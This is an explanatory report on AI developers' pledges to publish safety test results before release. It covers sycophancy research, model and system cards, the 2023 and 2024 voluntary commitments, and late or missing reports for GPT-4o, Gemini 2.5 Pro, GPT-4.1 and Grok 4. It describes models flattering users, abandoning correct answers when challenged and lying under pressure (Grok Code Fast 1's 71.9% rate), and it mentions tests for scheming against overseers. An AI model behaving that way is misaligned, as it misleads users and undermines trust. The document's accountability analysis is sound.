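# Company promises to publish AI safety test results, including sycophancy tests, before release

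## What a promise to publish safety tests before release covers

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, test new models for dangerous or unwanted behaviour before releasing them. Some of their promises cover only this testing, but since 2023 several companies have also promised to report on it. In December 2025, 42 US attorneys general asked 13 companies to go further and commit to publishing the results before releasing a model.

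The tests cover both catastrophic and everyday risks. Developers check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and some have more recently begun to check whether it flatters people into bad decisions. This flattery is one form of sycophancy and is harder to test for than it sounds.

### Sycophancy and its causes

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek the user's approval through flattery, agreement or validation, at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he plans to stop taking his blood-pressure tablets because he has felt fine for a month, and asks whether that sounds sensible. A sycophantic chatbot would congratulate him on listening to his body. A sound reply would explain that high blood pressure often has no symptoms and that he may be well because the tablets work, and would advise him to speak to his doctor before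 stopping.

Agreeing with a user is not always a fault. If the man had said that he would ask his doctor first, the right answer would have been to agree. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only "inappropriate agreement", which means endorsing what users claim, want or think of themselves when a good answer would correct them, add a caveat or push back. Readers of a published sycophancy score need to know whether the developer made this distinction, because a test that counts all agreement as failure also penalises correct answers.

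The usual explanation of sycophancy starts with how developers train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and choose the ones they prefer. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, then adjusts the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters like hearing that they are right, the reward model will score agreement highly. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that, in a statistical model of human preference judgments, a match with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives theorems on when a bias among raters will lead the reward model to favour agreement over correctness. Training the chatbot against such a reward can then enlarge the bias.

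Evidence from Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta suggests that raters' bias towards agreeable answers is weaker than the explanation implies. In three public collections of human preferences, raters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and ties were the most common outcome in all three. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right. But the collections differed sharply when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. Voters on Chatbot Arena, an open site where people compare models, favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 points, while raters in a collection built to capture diverse values leaned slightly against it. The bias seems to depend a good deal on who does the rating and what the developer asks of them.

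The same researchers found two further sources of inappropriate agreement. The first involves model graders, language models that developers often use in place of human raters to score another model's answers against written criteria. When the team trained a small model against criteria that stressed values such as empathy or supportiveness, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher than under criteria that played those values down. They had picked the values because they looked likely to cause trouble, so the result demonstrates a possible mechanism but is weak evidence of how common it is. The second source, personalisation, had a larger effect. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points.

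User approval is one of several causes of sycophancy, and a company can change any of them after a model goes on sale. OpenAI released a ChatGPT update without testing it for sycophancy or changing the model's name. The company's account of the update, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), lists a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a likely contributor to the sycophancy.

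### From a trained model to a release

Training produces a series of saved versions, called snapshots or checkpoints. Developers test several of these and choose a release candidate, the version they intend to ship. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that, for the most serious risks, the company evaluates multiple snapshots during training and bases its final judgment on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. The company also keeps a "helpful-only" version, without safeguards. A score may therefore come from a different version than the one customers eventually get, although Anthropic states that its card reports on the final snapshot unless it specifies otherwise.

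OpenAI described its own pre-release testing sequence in May 2025. A candidate model first went through offline evaluations, which are tests on fixed or simulated conversations without real users. Staff experts then spent time talking to it, which the company informally called "vibe checks". Next came safety evaluations, which could block a launch but dealt mostly with direct harms by malicious users. For models at the frontier of capability, OpenAI added tests for severe risks and "red teaming", in which people inside and outside the company try to provoke failures. Finally, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test to compare their reactions with those of everyone else, so some members of the public were using the candidate before its official launch.

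Outside testers may see yet another version of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that external evaluators test versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both. Fable and Mythos are themselves the same model, with identical weights (the numbers that training produces), but Fable is on general sale, while Mythos has looser safeguards and goes to vetted customers.

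Companies usually give a new model to employees first, then to outside users through previews, invited testing and staged access, before a general release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company put the model through alignment tests and a period of restricted internal use before releasing it in September 2026. Models can also change after general release. In the year after GPT-4o first appeared in ChatGPT, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness under the same name, but it reserved its public safety documents for "big new launches".

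### The documents

The model card is the oldest of the usual documents. Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in 2019 as a short description of a trained model, its intended uses and its performance. Their template has a place for ethical considerations but, as *EvalCards* (2025) notes, no dedicated structure for safety evaluations. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards and found technical categories of information more than 90% of the time, but safety-critical categories often less than half the time.

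Samadi (2026), in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*, defines a system card as a document, usually tied to a release or major update, that covers a system's capabilities, safety evaluations, risk classification, safeguards, limits and the reasoning behind its deployment. Samadi distinguishes system cards from technical reports, which mainly cover how the developer built a model and how well it performs, and from release notes, which announce features and availability and seldom contain much evidence.

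Companies use these labels inconsistently. Google DeepMind's "model cards" include a good deal of safety material. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) describes how the company split its safety case for Gemini 3 Pro between two documents. The short model card gives the conclusion that the model reached none of Google's critical capability levels, and a separate safety report defines those levels and gives the evidence for the conclusion. Meta used a single "Safety & Preparedness Report" for its model Muse Spark. So someone has to read a card published on release day to know whether it contains the promised test results.

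The Opus 5 card, one of the longer ones, runs to more than 190 pages and covers catastrophic risks, cyberattacks, harmful requests, the safety of agents (models that act on a computer), alignment, the model's own welfare, and capabilities. Its table of contents has no heading for sycophancy, so a reader has to know where companies report it. For a later model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic (2026) lists flattery and agreeing too readily among eight kinds of "misleading" behaviour. A model grader looked for these eight kinds in about 4,100 simulated sessions.

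Anthropic also publishes risk reports. The company says it publishes a system card with each model release, whereas a risk report covers all of its models at once and does not accompany every new one.

Finally, some companies maintain standing results pages. OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub holds a subset of the company's results. OpenAI said it would update the hub periodically, whereas system cards share safety metrics "at launch", according to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*. Anthropic's Transparency Hub condenses each system card into plain summaries. Such pages are easier to read than a 190-page file, but they are poor evidence of when results were published unless the company preserves the old versions. Samadi raises the same worry about system cards that have moved from fixed files to editable web pages.

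### Four promises and an invented model

A company that talks about safety testing and release may be promising any of four things:

- to test a model before release;
- to publish the fact that it tested;
- to publish the results;
- to publish the results before release.

Press statements easily shift between these four promises, but a company can fully keep three of them and break the fourth, as a hypothetical example will show.

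Larkfield, an imaginary company, chooses the release candidate of a chatbot called Heron on 2 March. From 3 to 20 March, its staff run safety tests, including one for sycophancy. On 1 April, Larkfield opens a preview to all paying subscribers and says in a blog post that Heron has passed "extensive safety testing, including for sycophancy". It makes Heron generally available on 14 April and publishes the system card, with the scores, on 6 May.

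| Promise | What Larkfield did | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Finished testing on 20 March | Yes |
| Publish that it tested | Blog post on 1 April | Yes |
| Publish the results | System card on 6 May | Yes |
| Publish the results before release | System card 35 days after the preview opened | No |

The 35 days are Heron's publication lag: the number of days from a model's first public availability to the publication of its safety results. As a formula,

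publication lag = date of results − date of first public availability.

A positive lag means the results came out after the release, zero means they came out the same day, and a negative lag means they came out before it. If Larkfield had published the card on 30 March, the lag would have been −2.

The length of the lag depends on the starting date. Counting from the preview is fairer, since anybody willing to pay could join it. Larkfield might prefer to count from general release on 14 April, which cuts the lag to 22 days. By that method, if it had published on 10 April, it could have claimed to be four days early, even though subscribers had by then used Heron for nine days.

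Outsiders can check some of the four promises more easily than others. Blog posts and system cards have dates, so anyone can check when they were published. But until the test results appear, the public must trust that Larkfield tested Heron in March and did so thoroughly, which is a large part of the reason for wanting the results.

### What decides whether a company kept its promise

Most disputes will be about which releases a promise covers. A new model with a new name is clearly covered, but updates are harder. Suppose that Larkfield updates Heron on 10 June, keeps the name and publishes nothing. The May card now describes a version that users no longer have, and its sycophancy score may also be out of date if the update changed the reward signals or the chatbot's memory. A promise about "rollouts" covers the update if the word has its ordinary sense of the moment when a model, or an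 update to one, starts reaching users, but a promise about "new models" does not. Nearly any reading of "public release" excludes internal use, though employees may rely on a model for weeks beforehand. Small tests with invited users are a borderline case, and a company that wants credit for its promise ought to state whether it covers them.

A reasonable minimum for a published result would be a finding about an identified version of the model, with enough description of the test to show what the finding measures. "We tested for sycophancy" is not a result, and "Heron is less sycophantic than its predecessor" barely is, since nobody can tell by how much or on what test. The version matters because scores can change from one version to the next. As Samadi notes, OpenAI warned in its card for o1, an earlier model, that it had tested a near-final version and that the released one might perform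 differently. In the Astra card, OpenAI cautions that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at their launch. Results can also be wrong at first. OpenAI published the Astra card on release day, 3 September 2026, and on 22 September it revised Astra's scores on a set of health evaluations because of a misconfiguration. Such a correction does not break a promise to publish before release, as long as the company dates it and leaves it visible.

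Companies mostly avoid the word "before" in these promises. Anthropic's phrase is "alongside each model release". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before Astra came out, promised fuller test results in the system card "at launch". It also gave some figures in advance, all of them about cyberattacks or unauthorised actions by the model. For example, the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that used tricks to obtain forbidden help with cyberattacks. The remaining results came out with the system card on the day of release.

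Publishing test results on the day a model is released satisfies a promise to publish them "alongside" the model or "at launch". Whether it satisfies a promise to publish "before" release depends on the hour, which is a poor way to judge a safety commitment. The purpose of early publication is a better guide. Results published a week ahead give researchers, regulators and customers some chance to object while the company can still hold the model back. If the results come out with the model, they help people decide whether to use it, but the company has already decided to release it.

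## 2023 and 2024: the first pledges to report safety tests

AI companies made two voluntary joint pledges in this period, and neither set a date for publishing test results. Seven companies made the first to the White House in July 2023. Sixteen made the second to the British and South Korean governments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024.

The first seven companies to sign were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) by EPIC, an American privacy group. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists all seven as signing again in Seoul, along with nine newcomers, including xAI, Mistral AI of France and Zhipu of China.

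| Question | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | New and significant public releases of generative models more powerful than the industry frontier | General-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones |
| What must companies publish? | Safety evaluations, important limitations, societal risks and the results of adversarial testing | A safety framework, information on how they carry out the commitments, and each model's capabilities and limitations |
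| What may they withhold? | Findings on dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to disclose | Anything that would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit |
| By when? | No date | The framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025; no date for test results |

### The White House commitments

In the sixth of eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies "commit to publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The wording on contents is weaker, since the reports "should include" the safety evaluations conducted, along with the other items in the table.

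The word "results" appears in this commitment only next to adversarial testing, or red-teaming, but a company that merely listed its other tests, without scores, would find it hard to argue that it had kept the commitment. In the introduction to the commitments, the White House described the companies' duty as testing their systems and "making the results of those assessments public". The stated purpose of the reports is also to let users understand a model's known capabilities and limitations, which a list of tests would hardly do.

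The scope is a bigger problem, because the commitments apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan as examples of models then on the market, but the word "current" is ambiguous. If it means July 2023, the promise covers every later model more powerful than those four, which now includes most of what the large developers sell. If it means the day of each release, a company releasing the world's second most powerful model would not have to publish a report. Neither reading clearly covers a small, cheap model or a change to an existing model's personality.

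The narrower exception lets companies withhold findings about dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, when publishing them would be irresponsible. Each company decides for itself when the exception applies, but it would struggle to use it to withhold a sycophancy score.

As for timing, the eight commitments contain nothing that requires a report before a release or on the same day:

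- The first commitment, on red-teaming, covers "all major public releases" within scope. Companies must disclose their testing procedures in their public reports, but the commitment has no deadline.
- The second, third and fourth deal with sharing information, protecting model weights and rewarding outsiders who find flaws. None has a date for publishing tests.
- The fifth, on marking AI-generated audio and images, does have a condition about time. It applies to systems that a company introduces after developing its marking method.
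- The sixth, on public reports, attaches them to releases without saying how soon they must follow.
- The seventh and eighth concern research on societal risks and uses of AI for public benefit, again with no date for test results.

The sixth commitment refers to tests of a model's "fitness for deployment", which implies that testing precedes release, but it sets no date for the report. The best case for a pre-release deadline comes from the introduction, where the White House held companies responsible for checking the safety of their products "before introducing them to the public" and listed publishing results as part of this duty. This could be read as requiring publication before release too, but it is a statement of principle, and it applies the timing to the safety of the product. The lack of a clear deadline mattered in the 2025 dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

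On the day the pledge was announced, Fortune (2023) noted that the companies had not said who would audit their technology or hold them accountable. The commitments were to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul pledge covers more models and asks for less reporting on each. A model that merely matches the best available counts as "frontier AI", so a company in second place cannot escape. The reporting promise, however, shrank. The text, as archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), repeats the White House heading about reporting capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses in a list of existing good practices. It leaves out the sentences that spelled out what the reports should contain. (AGORA is an online collection of AI laws and policies.)

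Eight numbered clauses, mostly about severe risks, replaced them. Clause I sets a time for testing: companies assess a model's risks at several stages, "including before deploying" it. Clauses II to IV require them to set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how they will stay below these, and in the extreme case not develop or deploy a model. Clause V commits them to improving their methods, and clause VI to assigning staff and resources to the work. None of these six clauses requires a company to publish a test result at any particular time.

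In clause VII, companies promise "public transparency" on how they implement the first six clauses. A company could plausibly satisfy this by describing its procedures without publishing any model's scores. It may also withhold commercially sensitive information if it judges that the harm of disclosure would outweigh the benefit to society, though it should still share the withheld details with trusted parties such as its home government. In clause VIII, companies promise to explain how outsiders take part in risk assessment, if they do, but neither clause sets a deadline.

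The only promise with a deadline was that each company would publish a safety framework by the French summit, and some signatories appear to have missed it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, lists twelve companies with published frameworks as of December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Ten of them were among the original sixteen signatories. The other six signatories, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, are not on the list, though METR may have excluded documents that it did not consider proper frameworks.

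*New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, an early post on the Effective Altruism Forum, welcomed the pledge as more real than most but warned that people paid almost no attention to what such company plans contained or whether the companies followed them.

### The companies' own frameworks

Three of the sixteen signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had detailed frameworks before Seoul, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). These frameworks set out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. METR's 2025 edition lists nine elements common to such documents, including capability thresholds and the security of model weights, but publishing test results is not one of them.

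In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to publish evaluation results after deployment where possible. Some would appear in the initial model card, and others later if a delay served safety. Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024 and made the commitment stricter, promising to publish summaries of its capability and safeguards reports when it deployed a model. The policy had reached version 2.2 by December 2025.

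OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023. In the text archived by AGORA as *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company promised to maintain a "dynamic (i.e., frequently updated) Scorecard". It would rate risk as low, medium, high or critical, before and after safeguards, in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI could deploy only models that scored medium or below after safeguards.

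OpenAI did not explicitly promise to publish the scorecard, but it made the scorecard one of the three parts of a public document, and critics reasonably expected to see it. OpenAI did not tie scorecard updates to model releases. Another forum post, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that there was no scorecard to look at when OpenAI adopted the framework.

OpenAI replaced this beta version in April 2025, announcing the change in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. It renamed the scorecard "Capabilities Reports" and said it would continue to publish its findings "with each frontier model release". It gave GPT-4o as an example of having done so, but the dates below show that this overstates its record.

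Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, just before the summit. The company said it was exploring ways to alert outside bodies when a model reached a threshold, but it did not promise to publish test results. The framework had reached version 3.0 by December 2025.

### GPT-4o and its system card

GPT-4o reached ChatGPT users on 13 May 2024, eight days before the Seoul summit opened. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) bears the date 8 August. Counting the remaining days of May, then June, July and the first eight days of August:

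publication lag = 18 + 30 + 31 + 8 = 87 days.

For most of that time, the public had only OpenAI's one-sentence statement at launch that GPT-4o did not score above medium risk in any category. The company's rules forbade it to deploy a model that scored above medium after safeguards, so readers could learn little more from the statement than that OpenAI had considered itself allowed to release GPT-4o. In late July, the company added a short scorecard to the launch page, with an overall rating of medium but no ratings by category.

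The GPT-4o system card reported test results much more fully than the launch statement. It rated the model low risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy, and borderline medium for persuasion, and gave the evidence for each rating. GPT-4o solved 19% of high-school-level hacking challenges, none at college level and 1% at professional level. In the persuasion tests, the model's text changed political opinions no more than professional human writing did overall, although it did better in three of twelve comparisons.

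OpenAI has a partial defence for the delay. It released GPT-4o in May with text output only, and the system card focuses on speech, which was still in a limited trial in August. More than 100 outside red-teamers tested successive versions from early March to late June, so OpenAI could not have published a complete account of their work at the May launch. But most of the tests for catastrophic risk concerned text and images, which the public had been using since May. OpenAI wrote that it had run those tests throughout development, with "a final sweep before model launch". If it meant the May launch, it had these results for almost three months before publishing them.

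OpenAI worked with two outside evaluation groups, METR and Apollo Research, to assess GPT-4o's capacity for autonomous action and for scheming against its overseers, but only after it had released the text version. Their findings were reassuring but could not have informed the decision to release it. *GPT-4o system card*, a critical post published soon after the card, called the arrangement better than nothing but argued that evaluation before deployment would have been much better.

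OpenAI presented the card as "consistent with our voluntary commitments to the White House", and it had a good case that the contents met those commitments. The 87-day delay didn't break them either, because they set no deadline for publication.

Companies could publish a model and its safety report on the same day, as Anthropic did with Claude 3 and its model card on 4 March 2024 and OpenAI did with o1 and its system card on 5 December. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists the system cards it had published for six products since signing the White House pledge: DALL·E 3, GPT-4's vision features, GPT-4o, o1, the video generator Sora and Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. It gives the month of each card from GPT-4o onwards but no release dates, so readers cannot tell from the list which one came late. For deep research, a tool already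 available to some customers, OpenAI promised a card "before we expand access". Such promises rarely used the word "before", and here it Applied only to the next group of users, not the first.

### Sycophancy in the early pledges

By the time of the GPT-4o card, researchers had already worked out how to measure sycophancy. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* in October 2023. Besides the analysis of human preferences described earlier, they tested five chatbots, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2, in four ways:

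- **Feedback.** The researchers asked for comments on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution, and varied whether the user claimed to like or dislike it. The chatbots praised the same text more when the user liked it and less when the user did not.
- **Challenges.** After the chatbot had answered a factual question, the user expressed doubt and asked whether it was sure. Chatbots often apologised and gave up correct answers. Claude 1.3, the worst case, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.
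- **Suggested answers.** The user mentioned a possible answer while professing to be unsure of it. A wrong suggestion reduced accuracy by up to 27%, in Meta's Llama 2.
- **Repeated errors.** The user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet and asked for an analysis. The chatbots often went along with the error, even for poems whose authors they could identify when asked directly.

These tests keep the question the same and change only what the user seems to believe. A chatbot that knows little will do badly in both conditions, so the difference between its scores isolates the effect of the user's opinion. The tests are much less informative about flattery in long, emotional conversations, where there may be no correct answer to abandon. Still, the team released its test data, so any developer could have run the tests on a new model and published the scores.

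Neither the White House commitments of 2023 nor the Seoul commitments of 2024 asked companies to report sycophancy tests. The White House singled out weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, self-replication, and societal risks such as bias and discrimination for particular attention in red-teaming. Sycophancy might count as a societal risk, or as a "significant limitation" under the sixth White House commitment. But that commitment covers evaluations a company has "conducted", so a developer that never tests for sycophancy has nothing to report. The Seoul clauses concentrate on severe risks, so they fit sycophancy even less well.

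The category in OpenAI's framework closest to sycophancy was persuasion, which concerns a model moving users towards its position rather than shifting towards theirs. GPT-4o could have scored low on persuasion and still done badly on a sycophancy test. OpenAI later dropped persuasion from the framework's tracked categories. For the 2025 version, METR lists only biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

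The GPT-4o card has no sycophancy test, but it has a short section on emotional reliance, the risk that people come to depend on the chatbot. During early testing, OpenAI noticed users speaking to the model as if they had formed a bond with it; one told it, "This is our last day together." These cases seemed harmless to the company, but it wanted to study how such attachments develop over longer periods. It published no measurement of how often such cases occurred.

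## February to August 2025: safety reports that came late or not at all

Between February and August 2025, OpenAI, Google and xAI released four AI products to the public without publishing safety reports the same day. The companies published reports on three of them three to six weeks later. OpenAI said it did not plan to publish one for the fourth, GPT-4.1.

| Product | First public availability | Safety report | Publication lag | Company's explanation |
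|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research (OpenAI) | 2 February, to Pro subscribers | 25 February | 23 days | It owed a card only when it widened access |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March, as an "experimental" release | 16 April; fuller version 28 April | 22 days; 34 to the fuller version | Cards come with the production launch |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | Mid-April | None planned | No report | It was "not a frontier model" |
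| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July | 20 August | 42 days | None in the card |

### OpenAI's deep research

Deep research is a ChatGPT tool that searches the web for some minutes and then writes a report on what it finds. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), ChatGPT Pro subscribers could use it from 2 February, with the Plus and Team plans to follow. OpenAI published its system card 23 days later, on 25 February, although TIME put the gap at 22 days.

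OpenAI published the card on the day it began offering the tool to Plus subscribers, as the programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted on his blog. The company had promised to publish it "when we widen access to Plus users", according to another blog post, *We're in Deep Research*. The post also reports that OpenAI believed it had a duty to disclose when it released a tool to Plus users, free users or software developers, but not when it released one only to Pro subscribers.

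OpenAI therefore kept its own promise about deep research, but only under a loose definition of private that included a release to Pro subscribers. Anyone could subscribe to Pro for $200 a month, compared with $20 for Plus. The White House commitments, which OpenAI had signed, refer to "public releases" and make no exception based on price.

OpenAI had results to publish in early February. Its *Deep Research System Card* (2025) states that the company carried out "rigorous safety testing" before the Pro launch. OpenAI's web page *Deep research system card* adds that the company used the time before the wider release for more human probing and automated tests of selected risks. This extra work was a poor reason to hold back the first results, since OpenAI could have published a second, fuller card later. The tool ran on an early version of o3, which OpenAI had not yet released on its own.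 Until 25 February, outsiders knew little about the tool's safety beyond OpenAI's overall rating of medium risk.

### Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and announced that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Google labelled the release "experimental" and published no safety results with it.

On 2 April, a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, told Fortune that the company had tested the model internally before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, the report had still not appeared (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Google also did not answer Fortune's question about whether the British or American government's AI institute had tested the model.

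Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, gave a fuller explanation to the news site TechCrunch on 3 April. According to TIME's later summary of her remarks, Google releases an experimental model in a limited way to collect feedback and improve it, then publishes the model card, describing tests already done, with the production launch. But days before Doshi spoke, Google had given the model to all of Gemini's free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions, because it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap".

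Doshi's account also weakens the case for waiting. If Google had already run the tests, it could have published the results with a note that the model might change.

The first model card came out on 16 April, when Google moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from "experimental" to "preview". Counting the remaining days of March and the first sixteen of April:

publication lag = 6 + 16 = 22 days.

Google's safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was six pages long according to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025), and eight according to TIME. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager". It lacked details of red-teaming, such as attempts to trick the model into giving instructions for biological weapons. Bankston thought this suggested that Google had not finished its safety tests before the release, and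 perhaps still had not. He said Google might instead have finished them but now be holding back results until a model reached all users.

A Google spokesperson told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion of broken commitments was "inaccurate", and that the company would publish a more complete safety report "once per model family". Bankston saw a risk in this schedule too, because a single report for the whole family might leave out versions retrained for a special purpose such as coding or cybersecurity. Developers often retrain models this way, and the new version can behave quite differently from the original.

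On 28 April, 34 days after the release, Google replaced the card with a 17-page version. In it, Google gave details of specific evaluations and concluded that the model had made "significant" but not yet dangerous advances in areas including hacking. Google also mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. The public had been using some version of the model for three months by late June, when Google published a longer technical report, according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*.

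### OpenAI's GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in mid-April 2025, the same week that it renewed its promise to publish findings "with each frontier model release". It then declined to publish a safety report because it considered GPT-4.1 "not a frontier model". It did publish a report at release for its reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which did better than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

The argument has some merit. If a weaker model adds no danger beyond what a stronger one from the same company already poses, readers learn little from a second long report on catastrophic risk. The Seoul commitments also cover only frontier models, and whether the White House commitments covered GPT-4.1 depends on how one interprets the word "current" in their reference to the frontier.

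But OpenAI had also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which was already a borderline case on persuasion. Kahn and Nolan observed that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the newer model had crossed a risk threshold. The excuse is weakest for everyday faults such as sycophancy, since a model can flatter its users without being near the frontier. Under OpenAI's rule, the company decides whether to publish any safety results based on its own judgment of a model's capability, and outsiders would need those results, among other things, to check that judgment.

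### xAI's Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, according to Microsoft's *Grok 4* page for cloud customers. Eight days later, Nolan (2025) noted in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that the model had no system card. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, complained that there was no information about any safety or dangerous-capability tests and that it was "unclear if any safety training was done". Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* reported that he also criticised Grok's "companion mode" for amplifying the emotional dependence that chatbots already encourage. Barak works for a competitor that has also published reports late, but he was right that the card was missing.

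TIME reported on 29 August that xAI had yet to release any safety report for Grok 4. This was out of date. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) bears the date 20 August, and a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, records a change to its text on 21 or 22 August, so it was public by then. Counting from the release:

publication lag = 22 + 20 = 42 days.

The card describes Grok 4 as it was available to customers in August. By then xAI had updated the system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before the user's message, with instructions to refuse harmful requests. According to the AI Lab Watch post, the model had "no meaningful safety guardrails" when it came out in July. The results in a late report may therefore make a model look safer than the version people were using before the report came out.

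On 21 or 22 August, xAI edited what the card said about outside testing. The first version credited the UK AI Security Institute with testing Grok 4's hacking ability. xAI removed the institute's name but kept the claim that "third-party testing" had found the model less able than a human professional, and left the date at the top unchanged. Its reason is unknown. The edit matters because xAI had signed the Seoul commitments, though not the White House ones, and so had promised to explain how governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risk.

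Outsiders can use even an imperfect model card to check whether a company followed its own safety rules. A week after publishing its new safety framework, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1. Its card reported that the model lied in 71.9% of cases on a test of honesty under pressure, though the framework allowed deployment only if the rate was below 50%. xAI argued that a coding tool posed little risk, but the framework contained no exception for coding tools.

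### The parliamentarians' letter

On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians revived the dispute over Gemini with a letter accusing Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". PauseAI UK, which campaigns against the rapid development of advanced AI, organised the letter. The signatories, who later numbered 63, included members of the Westminster, Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, signed it, as did the Bishop of Oxford, who asked TIME's readers to imagine a carmaker inviting the public to report when its cars' brakes failed.

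In PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind, the signatories made three demands:

- Google should treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, whatever label the release carries.
- It should publish a timeline for the safety reports on all future models.
- It should state, for each model, which governments and independent groups are testing it and when.

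The letter has one error that favours its case. It dates the first model card to "a month" after the release, but the gap was 22 days. The signatories correctly said that Google had not told journalists whether the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model.

Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments. It said that its models underwent rigorous checks "as part of our development process", including by the UK institute, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". It told TIME that the outside testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But Google acknowledged that the UK institute had received the model only after its public release on 25 March, so the institute's checks were part of development only if development continued after release.

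The British government had been milder. Feryal Clark, a junior technology minister, told Parliament on 7 July that the government expected the companies "to stand by their agreements", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). She mentioned no penalty for those that did not. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, concluded that voluntary commitments were "just not working" and called for regulation.

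### Whether Google broke a promise

Since April, critics had pointed to several pledges. Nolan and Kahn listed the White House and Seoul commitments and a voluntary code of conduct from the G7 group of wealthy democracies, which Google had agreed to follow in October 2023. All three include a promise to report publicly on what models can and cannot do, which the critics took to mean publishing a report when a model is deployed.

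Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety practices of AI companies, disagreed with the letter, noting that neither the Seoul promise to report publicly nor the White House promise to publish reports on new models sets a deadline. He added that other companies, particularly Meta and xAI, were far worse at publishing test results, and that Google ranked third at worst.

Stein-Perlman is right about the wording. Neither pledge set a date for test results, and the G7 passage has no deadline either. PauseAI UK's own demands support his reading, because the signatories would not have needed to ask Google to define deployment and set a date for reports if the pledges had already done so.

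The critics explain the purpose of the promise better. The White House reports were meant to help users understand a model's limits, and Gemini's users had no report for three weeks. Most people who hear a company promise a report on each new model will assume that the report comes with the model. If Google meant something else, it could have said so when it signed, for instance by promising a report within a month. Google could not easily have argued that the pledge didn't cover Gemini 2.5 Pro, because it had publicly said that the model beat its rivals. The pledge also makes no exception for public releases labelled experimental.

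There is also a reasonable argument for a short delay, since companies that must publish on release day may rush the tests or pull safety staff away from more important work. Google could not easily use this argument, because it said it had tested the model before releasing it.

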